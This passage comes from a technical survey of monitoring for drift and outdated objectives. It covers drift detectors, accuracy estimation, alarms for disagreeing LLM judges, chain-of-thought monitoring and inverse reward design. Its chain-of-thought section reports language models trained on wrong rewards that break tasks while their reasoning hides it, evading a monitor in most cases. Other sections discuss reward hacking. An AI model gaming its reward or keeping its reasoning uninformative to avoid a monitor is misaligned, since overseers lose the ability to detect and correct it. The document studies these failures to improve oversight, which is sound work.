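Often nobody knows in advance which of a system's inputs will change, so drift detectors compare a whole sample of new inputs with a sample of old ones. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built at American Express for very large datasets. It splits the model's training data, a later reference sample from the same conditions, and a new sample into small batches. It then measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch. If nothing has changed, the two distances should be equal on average, and a t-test checks whether they are.

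With batching, one version of the detector could use 10,000 cases from each sample with the same amount of computation that a standard test needed for 100. Tan and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 100 features. When the average of every feature rose by 0.03 standard deviations, the batched version missed 25% of the changes and the standard test missed 96%. A much simpler test, which checks each feature separately, missed none. But when the features became slightly correlated, the simple test missed at least 91% of the changes, because no single feature looked different. A batched detector with another measure of distance missed at most 5% of these changes.

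No single distance worked best for every change, so Tan and colleagues also trained a small neural network to combine several tests. It classified 71.4% of cases correctly, compared with 57.5% for the best single test, but it raised more false alarms. To train it, they needed 170 earlier cases in which they knew whether drift had occurred.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these detectors miss changes that alter the correct answers but not the inputs. Anyone who relies on the detectors therefore has to assume that a harmful change will show up in the inputs.

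#### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In practice, drift alarms do not always match changes in measured accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. A classifier checked each image for 14 conditions. The drift detector compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one, using both the images and the classifier's outputs.

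When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the change in the X-rays was obvious to radiologists. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the conditions, barely changed during the first wave, but the drift detector raised an alarm after a delay.

The AUROC may have stayed steady because the change did the classifier no harm, which would make the alarm unnecessary. But Kore and colleagues took their labels from a program that searches radiologists' reports for the same 14 conditions, and COVID-19 is not one of them. A classifier that never identified the new disease would have scored just as well. The steady AUROC therefore shows that the classifier was still good at its old task, without showing whether that task still met the hospitals' needs.

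A drift alarm can also reveal that an accuracy check has become outdated. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women because its patients are 90% men. The expected error rate is 11%. If the proportions of men and women among the patients reverse, the true rate becomes 19%, but the monthly check will still give about 11% until somebody changes the sample.

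The detectors needed many images. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of male patients, a test with 4,000 images in each group detected an increase of 40%, while a test with 500 never came close to detecting the change. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. With 4,000 images, adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the test to detect a change, but for patients over 65 it took 30%.

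#### A change that cannot matter

Kore and colleagues could not be sure whether the pandemic had harmed their classifier. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, avoided this problem by constructing a change that was certain to do no harm. Their chest X-ray classifiers first turn each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and then calculate their outputs as

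z = W·h + b,

where W and b are fixed. If W·δ = 0, adding δ to h leaves every output as it was. The researchers made six changes of this kind. A detector that watched h raised an alarm for all six, and a detector that watched the outputs raised none.

They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The detector that monitored h raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and the one that monitored the outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised false alarms 3% to 7% of the time. The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.75, but two better classifiers gave the same result for the changes that could do no harm.

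### Alarms for harmful changes only

Some newer monitors are designed to ignore harmless changes. In a method that Amoukou and colleagues published in 2024, a second model is trained on old labelled cases to predict how large the first model's error will be. The monitor raises an alarm if the share of new cases with a high predicted error grows too much. The method assumes that whatever accompanied large errors in the old data still does so in the new data.

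A simplified version of this method did poorly when Badea and colleagues tested it, but they don't count that as evidence against the original. Their error predictors explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error, so they gave the monitor little information about it.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents another approach, a monitor called D3M that tracks disagreement between models on new data instead of measuring the shift itself. The reasoning is that if every model that fits the old data gives the same answers on the new data, the deployed model is probably still right. If these models disagree, the old data are no longer enough to determine the right answer. D3M provably detects deterioration under certain assumptions about the change. However, disagreement is informative only if the old labels are still a good guide to the right answers.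 If a new rule reverses the right answers, the models may all agree on wrong answers.

Which signal works best can also depend on how harm is measured. Badea and colleagues tested which unlabelled signals best predicted the damage from their image changes. For the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the truth, the best signal was the average change in those probabilities. Its typical error was less than half that of a simple baseline. For AUROC, the same signal did worse than the baseline, and a signal based on h did best. A hospital would therefore need to decide which kind of error matters to it before choosing a monitor.

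The amount of data can also affect which falls in accuracy count as harmful. In their comparison of monitors, Nguyen and colleagues counted a fall as harmful if it was more than about 4.8 percentage points, the smallest fall they could confidently distinguish from chance with 1,280 cases. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases would halve it to about 2.4 points. The 4.4-point fall on the bank-marketing dataset would then count as harmful, and their monitor's constant alarms on that dataset would be correct detections instead of false alarms.

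*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems (2026)* adds that harmful-shift detectors of this kind raise an alarm but don't connect it to any procedure for responding.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, but they also designed one that works under many. Their method, average thresholded confidence, uses the confidence that a classifier assigns to each of its answers. Suppose a classifier got 900 of 1,000 old cases right. The method sets a threshold so that 100 of these cases, as many as the classifier got wrong, have a confidence below it. If 250 of 1,000 new cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The cases below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong, as long as the totals match.

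Garg and colleagues compared this estimate with others on standard image and text datasets. One uses the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy. Another uses the rate at which two separately trained models disagree as the estimated error rate. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data and type of change | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
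|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, collected differently | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, collected differently | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence had the smallest error in every row, but its errors were much larger when familiar categories contained unfamiliar subtypes, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. An estimate off by 18 points could make a failing classifier look acceptable.

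The method assumes that the share of low-confidence answers will keep matching the share of wrong ones. Garg and colleagues prove that this assumption holds in a simple model where a classifier relies on two clues, one always reliable and one not, when only the unreliable clue's connection to the answer changes. If the values of the reliable clue also move into a narrower range, the two shares can stop matching, and the method then overestimates accuracy.

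If only the right answers change, the estimate stays the same. For example, if a classifier labels every scanned parcel as delivered, its confidence would be the same after the depot rule as before, so the estimate would not show the fall in its accuracy.

### When judges disagree

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the work of other models, often without any correct grades to check the graders against. Even then, disagreements between graders put a lower limit on how many mistakes they made. If two graders each classify 100 parcels as damaged or intact and disagree about 30 of them, one grader must be wrong about each of those 30. Together they made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one of them made 15 or more.

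The judges' totals alone can be enough. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, use an example with 100 items and two possible answers, a and b. One judge answers "a" 60 times and the other only 20 times. Let Q be the unknown number of items whose right answer is a. The second judge can be right about at most 20 of these Q items. The first judge gave only 40 "b" answers, so it can be right about at most 40 of the other 100 − Q items. The highest possible accuracies are therefore

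20/Q for the second judge on a, and 40/(100 − Q) for the first judge on b.

Raising Q lowers the first figure and raises the second. The best compromise is Q = 33, which gives 60.6% and 59.7%. So if a company requires every judge to be at least 60% accurate on each type of item, it can be certain that one of them has failed, whatever the right answers are. The alarm doesn't show which judge failed. If the requirement were 50%, there would be no alarm, because both judges could pass at several values of Q.

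#### The 25-comparison test

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applied the method to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges decide which of two language models gave the better answer, or call it a tie. The two judges were a panel of the benchmark's authors and GPT-4.

| | First model better | Second model better | Tie |
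|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' panel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |

According to the paper, any accuracy requirement above 46% would set off the alarm. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) likewise reports an alarm at 50% for the same comparisons. The counts don't support either figure. With the answer key in the last row, the panel could have been right about 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 about 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 ties. These accuracies are all at least two-thirds, and the key is consistent with the record of how the two judges' answers matched up across the 25 comparisons. No key allows both judges to do better than two-thirds on all three answers, so only a requirement above two-thirds would set off the alarm.

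This makes the alarm much weaker than reported. Human experts had also voted on these comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them on only one of the seven they considered ties. A company that required 50% accuracy would have received no alarm, even though its judge was only 14% accurate on ties.

#### Agreement in error

The method can't detect judges that agree on wrong answers, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out. Two judges that give the same answers to every question might both be perfect, so logic alone can't show that either is wrong. Without an answer key, a company has to assume that its judges won't all make the same mistakes. That assumption is doubtful when the judges are language models with similar training or the same instructions.

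The method also assumes that each question has a right answer, but human experts agreed on only about 80% of the MT-Bench comparisons. If people disagree because a question has no single right answer, an alarm may be caused by a fault in the test rather than in the judges.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read this text for signs that the first is pursuing something other than what people asked for. This seems a promising way to detect outdated objectives, because a system might write that it is filling the vans to collect more scans.

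In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested whether a model's chain of thought remains useful for monitoring when the reward is wrong. They trained three language models on three tasks. For each pairing of model and task, they trained one copy with a reward that matched the stated task and another with a reward that favoured something else.

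| Task as stated | What the wrong reward favoured |
|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Score two responses that people like equally | Preferring the response from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others |

The copies trained with the wrong reward did what that reward favoured in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for the other copies. The monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the task and the model's reasoning, but not its final output. It flagged only 18% of the outputs that violated the task. On a combined score that also penalises false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.13.

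On the word-limit task, models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. On the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful clues, such as a draft of the faulty code. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the stronger GPT-5.6-Luna raised the combined score by just 0.09.

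Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted the instructions. The average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. This result is relevant to outdated objectives, which often don't contradict any explicit instruction. But the experiment used rewards that were wrong from the start, so it doesn't show how a model's reasoning changes when a correct reward becomes outdated.

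The monitor had a correct statement of what people wanted but lacked evidence of what the model was doing, and it depended on the model's reasoning to provide that evidence. For the word-limit task, counting the words in the output would have caught every violation. That kind of check is harder when nobody knows in advance what the reward has encouraged.

Yan and Hewitt therefore tried to make the reasoning more informative without using knowledge of the fault. They gave another language model examples of outputs and the rewards they received, and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They chose the description that most increased an untrained model's reward, then trained a new copy to mention it in its reasoning. According to one description, the reward favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality.

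After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of violations instead of 18%, and the combined score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The models still violated the task in 79% of their outputs, so the training mainly helped by making violations easier to see. The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the scoring task. The correct reward for that task favoured equal scores because people had liked both responses equally, but it looked like a fault when described as a preference for ties "regardless of response quality".

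## Treating the written objective as evidence of what was meant

When a monitor raises an alarm, the monitored system still pursues the written objective until somebody intervenes. Another approach is to change how the system interprets that objective. A written reward is good evidence of what its designer wants in the conditions the designer had in mind, but weak evidence of what the designer wants in other conditions. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses the written reward to infer which rewards the designer might have meant. The system then plans cautiously in situations that those rewards score differently.

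### From one written reward to many possible ones

The method describes each path a robot can take by its feature counts φ, such as the number of dirt and grass squares it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and a path's total reward is w·φ, the sum of each count times its weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the reward they intend:

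P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃).

Here w̃ is the written reward, w* is the intended reward and M is the training environment. φ̃ stands for the average feature counts of a robot that pursues w̃ in M, and β represents the designer's skill. If β is 0, the designer writes rewards at random. If β is very large, the designer almost always writes one that leads to the best available behaviour.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that a candidate w is the intended reward:

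P(w* = w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the candidate's probability before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, where φ describes the behaviour each reward would have produced in training. Without Z(w), a candidate that gave every path a high reward would seem likely for that reason alone.

Z(w) is hard to calculate, because there may be infinitely many possible written rewards and each requires its own plan. One approximation uses a random sample of them, plus the candidate itself. The other adds up over paths instead of rewards:

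Z(w) ≈ (sum of exp(w·φ) over all possible paths)^β.

This version makes inverse reward design a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

### Lavaland on nine squares

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, where lava appears only after training. A three-by-three grid is enough to show how the method works. The robot starts in the middle of the left column, and the target is in the middle of the right column. The robot can go straight across the centre square or take a detour over three dirt squares. In training, the centre square is grass. The designer sets the reward at 10 for the target, −1 for each dirt square and −5 for grass, and leaves the weight for lava at 0 because they haven't thought of lava.

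| Centre square | Straight across | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, in training | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Lava, with the written weight of 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Lava, if its intended weight is −10 | 0 | 7 |
| Lava, if its intended weight is +10 | 20 | 7 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally makes the detour in training and drives through the lava afterwards.

The training map provides some information about grass. Suppose the intended weight for grass is equally likely to be −5 or −1, β is 1, and half of the rewards the designer could have written lead to each route. If the intended weight is −5, the probability that the designer writes a reward leading to the detour is e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁵), or 88%. If it is −1, going straight is worth 9 instead of 5, and that probability is 12%. The written reward leads to the detour, so the probability that the intended weight is −5 rises from 50% to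 88%.

No path in training crosses lava, so the lava weight affects neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w), and its probabilities don't change. Skalse and colleagues analysed the same ambiguity for learned rewards, but here the robot keeps all the candidates instead of choosing one.

Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. A robot that maximises expected reward still drives through the lava, because the average weight is 0 and the straight route is worth 10 on average. Averaging removes the effect of the uncertainty. A risk-averse planner takes the detour because it compares the worst cases, which are 0 for the straight route and 7 for the detour.

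Worst-case planning depends on where each candidate reward has its zero. Adding a constant to every path's total under one candidate doesn't change which path is best under that candidate, but it can change which candidate gives a path its lowest total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways of setting the zero, and giving the average behaviour in training a value of zero under every candidate worked best. They also found it more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole path, because the robot has only a sample of candidates, and a single candidate may not contain the worst weight for every kind of terrain.

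### When two signals stop agreeing

In another test, the robot recognises terrain with two sensors that always agreed in training. After training, it encounters lava, which one sensor reads as grass and the other reads as the target. Suppose the target is worth 10 and grass −5, as before. Only the combined weight of the two sensors affected the robot's behaviour in training, so these values could depend on either sensor or a mix of both. A lava square could therefore be worth anything from −5 to 10, while the real target is worth 10 in every case. A risk-averse robot goes to the real target even if a lava square is closer.

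The depot rule has the same structure. Suppose the parcel company's log records each scan and also whether the van took the parcel to the customer's address. Under the old rule these always went together, so the one point could have been for the scan, for the visit or partly for each. Let a be the part for the scan, between 0 and 1. Under the new rule, suppose that overfilled vans produce 990 scans and 800 visits, while the old routes produce 970 scans and 945 visits. The two plans are then worth

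990a + 800(1 − a) = 800 + 190a for the overfilled vans, and
970a + 945(1 − a) = 945 + 25a for the old routes.

The written objective sets a to 1, which gives the overfilled vans the higher score. Both plans score lowest when a = 0, but the old routes then score 145 points higher, so a risk-averse dispatch system would keep the old routes.

This doesn't contradict the proofs about identical records, because the system has an additional record of the conditions in which the designer tested the objective. That record isn't computed from the objective, so it can serve as a reference point, though an incomplete one. The system can use it to infer that the value of a depot scan is unknown, but not that the value is zero.

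### Results in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a robot entered lava on test maps with 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The training maps had 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the simpler experiments, where the robot had a feature for lava or for each sensor's readings, it entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when it took the written reward literally.

Designers cannot be expected to include a feature for something they never thought of, so in the harder experiments the robot saw each square as 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these terrains. The examples included no lava, so the formula gave it an arbitrary value. Many other formulas would have led to the same behaviour in training while giving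 lava a low value, so the risk-averse robot still avoided it.

The method did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. The literal robot did worse too, because the classifier could mistake a lava square for the target. A real system that sorts everything into familiar categories before calculating its reward would have the same problem.

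### Getting more information from the designer

A written reward shows only which behaviour the designer considers best in training. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid a night flight. She adjusts her booking assistant's reward until the assistant picks the right flight from a training list, a $7 non-stop daytime flight. She doesn't notice that the reward has no penalty for night flights, and the assistant later books a cheap one. Under their method, she would have chosen between two faulty rewards, one that leads the assistant to pick a $6 night flight from the training list and one that leads it to pick an $8 daytime flight. Her choice would have shown that she would pay extra to avoid flying at night.

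Questions about second-best options can reveal a lot. Choosing the best of five rewards has five possible outcomes, but comparing them in pairs can reveal their full order, which has 120 possibilities. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five answers to small questions led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. However, Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from training. Questions about the parcel company's old conditions would not have revealed the value of a depot scan.

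Designers can also write a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* treats each one as independent evidence about the same intended reward and multiplies the probabilities:

P(w* = w | w̃₁, w̃₂, …) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · P(w̃₂ | w, M₂) · …

In studies with 30 people designing rewards for grid worlds and 60 designing them for a simulated robot arm, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% lower regret in new environments. The researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, so the studies left out the work of deciding what it should do. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain, and it largely disappeared when each contained two or all five. After a change, a designer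 could use this method to write a reward for the new conditions alone, but would first have to know about the change.

In He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the robot proposes test environments before release, choosing those where the designer's answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the intended reward. The current reward often fails in these environments. In a simplified driving task, this method improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster than the alternatives did. The search covers only environments that the developers can supply or simulate, so He and Dragan warn that very different conditions after release could still cause failures.

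*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a robot that keeps asking its designer questions after release. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches, asks the designer to compare rewards in each one, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In 12 × 12 grids with simulated answers, it found the intended reward exactly after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. A version limited to one training environment came close after about 50 answers but never found it exactly. When each batch introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 answers. The reward had contained a weight for each of these features from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can handle a feature nobody has listed.

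### Uncertain rewards in larger systems

Inverse reward design has to make plans for many different rewards, which is slow in complex environments. Most recent methods for larger systems estimate uncertainty in other ways. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five separate estimates of each action's value and combines them into a score:

J = μ / (1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h)).

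Here μ is the average of the five estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the rewards that human raters give. The parameters λ, α and β control the size of the discount. In Singha's experiments, λ was 2 and α and β were both 0.5. With these values, if μ is 4 and both standard deviations are 1, the score falls to 4/3.

Singha tested this on grids with trap squares that give 4 points but count against the true objective. On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent averaged 16.2 visits to the trap and the discounting agent almost none. In a comparison on the largest grid, discounting reduced visits by 93.6%. But an agent that never moved would also avoid traps, and it isn't clear that the discounting agent completed its task. Its true return on the smallest grid was −4.0, which is what an agent gets for losing 0.1 on each of the 40 permitted steps without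 reaching the goal. Its observed return of 9.1 would fit an agent that reached the goal. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but they differ by 13.1.

The raters were simulated, and Singha made one especially inconsistent about the trap, so their disagreement pointed to the square the agent needed to avoid. Without the raters, the agent still averaged only 4 visits, so the disagreement between its own estimates also helped. In a simulated walking task, discounting kept the return near 110, the level of a separately trained steady walker. Standard methods reached about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting flaws in the simulator.

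The method assumes that people or estimates disagree most where the reward is most wrong, which would not be true of the depot rule. Each depot scan reliably earns one point, so the five estimates would soon agree, as would raters who saw only "delivered" on a screen. In inverse reward design, by contrast, experience with depot scans does not remove the uncertainty about them, because that uncertainty comes from their absence in training.

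Singha's formula also raises negative values when it should lower them. If μ is −9 and the discount divides it by 3, the score rises to −3, and the agent prefers this uncertain action to one whose value is known to be −4. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case among all rewards that have a correlation of r with the written one. They measure this correlation on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the system's old routes. They prove that a new policy improves the true reward by at least

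r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(D − G²).

G is the gain in written reward, and D measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the reference policy's. Each reward is measured in units of its own standard deviation. If r is 0.6 and G is 1, a policy with a D of 1.25 is certain to improve the true reward by at least 0.2. With the same r and G, a policy with a D of 2 could lower it by 0.2. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that also penalised departures from a reference policy.

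This guarantee covers only situations and actions that the reference policy produced. For any others, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be. Once all couriers scan at the depot, every plan includes a step that the old routes never included, so every plan has an arbitrarily bad worst case and the method gives no way to choose between them.

Developers can apply similar rules to the reward models that score a language model's answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways of combining the scores from several reward models: using the average, using the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. It argues for a single model that predicts a probability distribution over rewards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes generating several answers and choosing the one with the highest score after subtracting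 a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty targets answers unlike those the reward model learned from, so it may not help if people stop wanting a familiar kind of answer.

Other work relies more on people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the written reward but corrects steps that earn too much, based on whether people prefer the resulting behaviour or a reference policy's. On benchmark tasks, this worked substantially better than learning a new reward from preferences alone. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help a person build structures in the game Minecraft when the assistant doesn't know the design beforehand. The assistant predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, so it needs a realistic model of how people behave.

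### Where inverse reward design fails

These methods can find the intended reward only if it is among the candidates. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) points out that they infer which candidate is right without checking whether any is. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm away to keep it at a distance, but the robot has no feature for distance from people, so it learns something else from the push. A system can also become confident in a wrong answer. When Mindermann and colleagues simulated a designer whose intended reward involved interactions between features, a system that considered only linear rewards ended up with little uncertainty but chose badly in new environments.

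A single reward also has to suit both the old and the new environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who confuses two switches, one of which leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward the supervisor considers correct makes the robot press the wrong switch, so Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that inverse reward design cannot work here. Their conclusion depends on rewarding the robot for which switch it presses. A reward for reaching the safe state would be correct both under the supervisor's beliefs and with the real switches, just as separate rewards for early and broken parcels would have stayed correct after the roadworks.

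The system's features have to record what is new in the environment. If the parcel company's log contains only the word "scanned", a depot scan looks exactly like a door scan from training. The system is then no more uncertain about the value of a depot scan than of a door scan, so it overfills the vans.

The record of the training environment has to be accurate too. Suppose the robot on the nine-square grid has a record that wrongly puts lava in the centre during training. Under the written reward it would have driven straight across the lava, so it infers that the designer approved of crossing it. With the same assumptions as before, the probability it gives to lava having a weight of −10 falls from one in three to about one in 2,000. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies the related mistake of a robot being wrong about what options a person had. In the most extreme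 case, the robot's beliefs move strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

Even when all these conditions hold, caution can prevent useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. If lava's intended weight were +10 on the nine-square grid, the detour would lose 13 points. Liampas found that some cautious planners stayed near the start and calls this problem "blindness to success".

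Penalising variance can be even worse than planning for the worst case. The straight route on the grid is worth 0, 10 or 20, depending on the candidate, with an average of 10 and a variance of about 67. If the planner subtracts the variance from the average, the route scores about −57, so the robot would prefer a route worth −50 under every candidate, even though the straight route is never worth less than 0.

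After the depot rule, the dispatch system has no familiar option to fall back on. If a depot scan had its own unknown weight, possibly as low as −5, no delivery worth one point could offset it, and a worst-case planner would leave every parcel at the depot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the system will need to query the designer further.

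## People, frozen baselines and declared limits as reference points

A cautious dispatch system that encounters depot scans for the first time needs information from outside its objective. That information can come from a person, a stored record of the system's earlier behaviour or values, or a list of the conditions in which people trust the objective. These reference points help detect different things, and each can go out of date.

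| Reference point | What it can detect | Main costs | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Harm that the person can see when asked | The person's time | Old answers stay in use after a change |
| A frozen baseline | Departures from earlier behaviour or values | Lost improvements, extra computing | The old behaviour stops being good |
| Declared limits | Conditions outside a written list | Lost service, a fallback for when the system stops | Changes occur that nobody listed |

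### Asking a mentor

In the game CoinRun, agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent would do better if it could ask for help. The mentor was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked, the mentor chose the action for that step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels.

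The agent needs a rule for when to ask. Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. In one, the agent asked when its most probable action had a lower probability than was usual in training. Two other rules used an anomaly detector, which learns what observations look like in training and measures how far a new one departs from them. One detector used the image on the screen, and the other used the agent's internal representation of it.

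The agent collected the coin more often with every rule than it did without help. But under the uncertainty rules, it mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random steps worked better than all five uncertainty rules and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions help because some come early, before the agent has made a mistake. For example, an agent that spends 20 steps near the coin and asks at random in 10% of steps has an 88% chance of asking there at least once.

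To estimate how well a rule could perform, the researchers trained two more rules on the new levels, which a developer could not normally do. Both did far better than asking at random. The rule that took the screen as input triggered a request in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used only the agent's internal representation triggered requests less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to do so near ledges. The representation apparently left out the coin, which would explain why the agent's own uncertainty was such a poor guide to when to ask.

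Random asking also did well in a larger comparison. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method was best in more than three. Random asking, at a rate chosen beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The experts were simulated and each request carried a fixed penalty, whereas a real supervisor may be busy or tired. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) notes that robots that ask too often overload their supervisors, while those that ask too late may fail beyond recovery. The robot in that study learns when to ask from records of when earlier help was useful.

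Language-model agents can also learn to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded agents for well-chosen requests on 120 training tasks. On new tasks, the agents asked for more of the help they needed and made fewer needless requests. Training on database tasks also improved their requests on software tasks, and vice versa. They learned to recognise uncertainty they couldn't resolve alone. The dispatch system has no such uncertainty about depot scans, so it wouldn't ask about them, but random phone calls to customers don't depend on the system noticing anything.

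### When asking can prevent a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes without asking constantly. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe when the input is x. The probability of getting through T steps safely is then

μ(x₁, a₁) · μ(x₂, a₂) · … · μ(x_T, a_T).

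The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. To make those answers useful elsewhere, the paper assumes that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for x, and L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, the general answer is no. If the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, there are environments where a catastrophe becomes almost certain, although the mentor would have avoided it. The proof divides the inputs into many sections whose right answers are unrelated. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L equal to 1 and 100 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,900 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. This leads to about 495,000 wrong guesses, each with an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing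 a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

The answer changes if the mentor follows a policy from a class simple enough to learn. The agent then mostly does what it has learned from the mentor. It asks for help when the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that, over time, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophes to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor.

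"Over time" can mean a very long time. Ignoring constant factors, the first paper's limit on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of input dimensions. For a million steps, the limit is 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten.

Both papers also assume that the mentor's policy never changes. The agent keeps the mentor's old answers and treats similar inputs as familiar from then on. If a new rule changes the right answer but not the input, the distance rule does not prompt the agent to ask again. The agent also asks a small share of its questions at random, and only those could reveal the change.

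### Revising the objective

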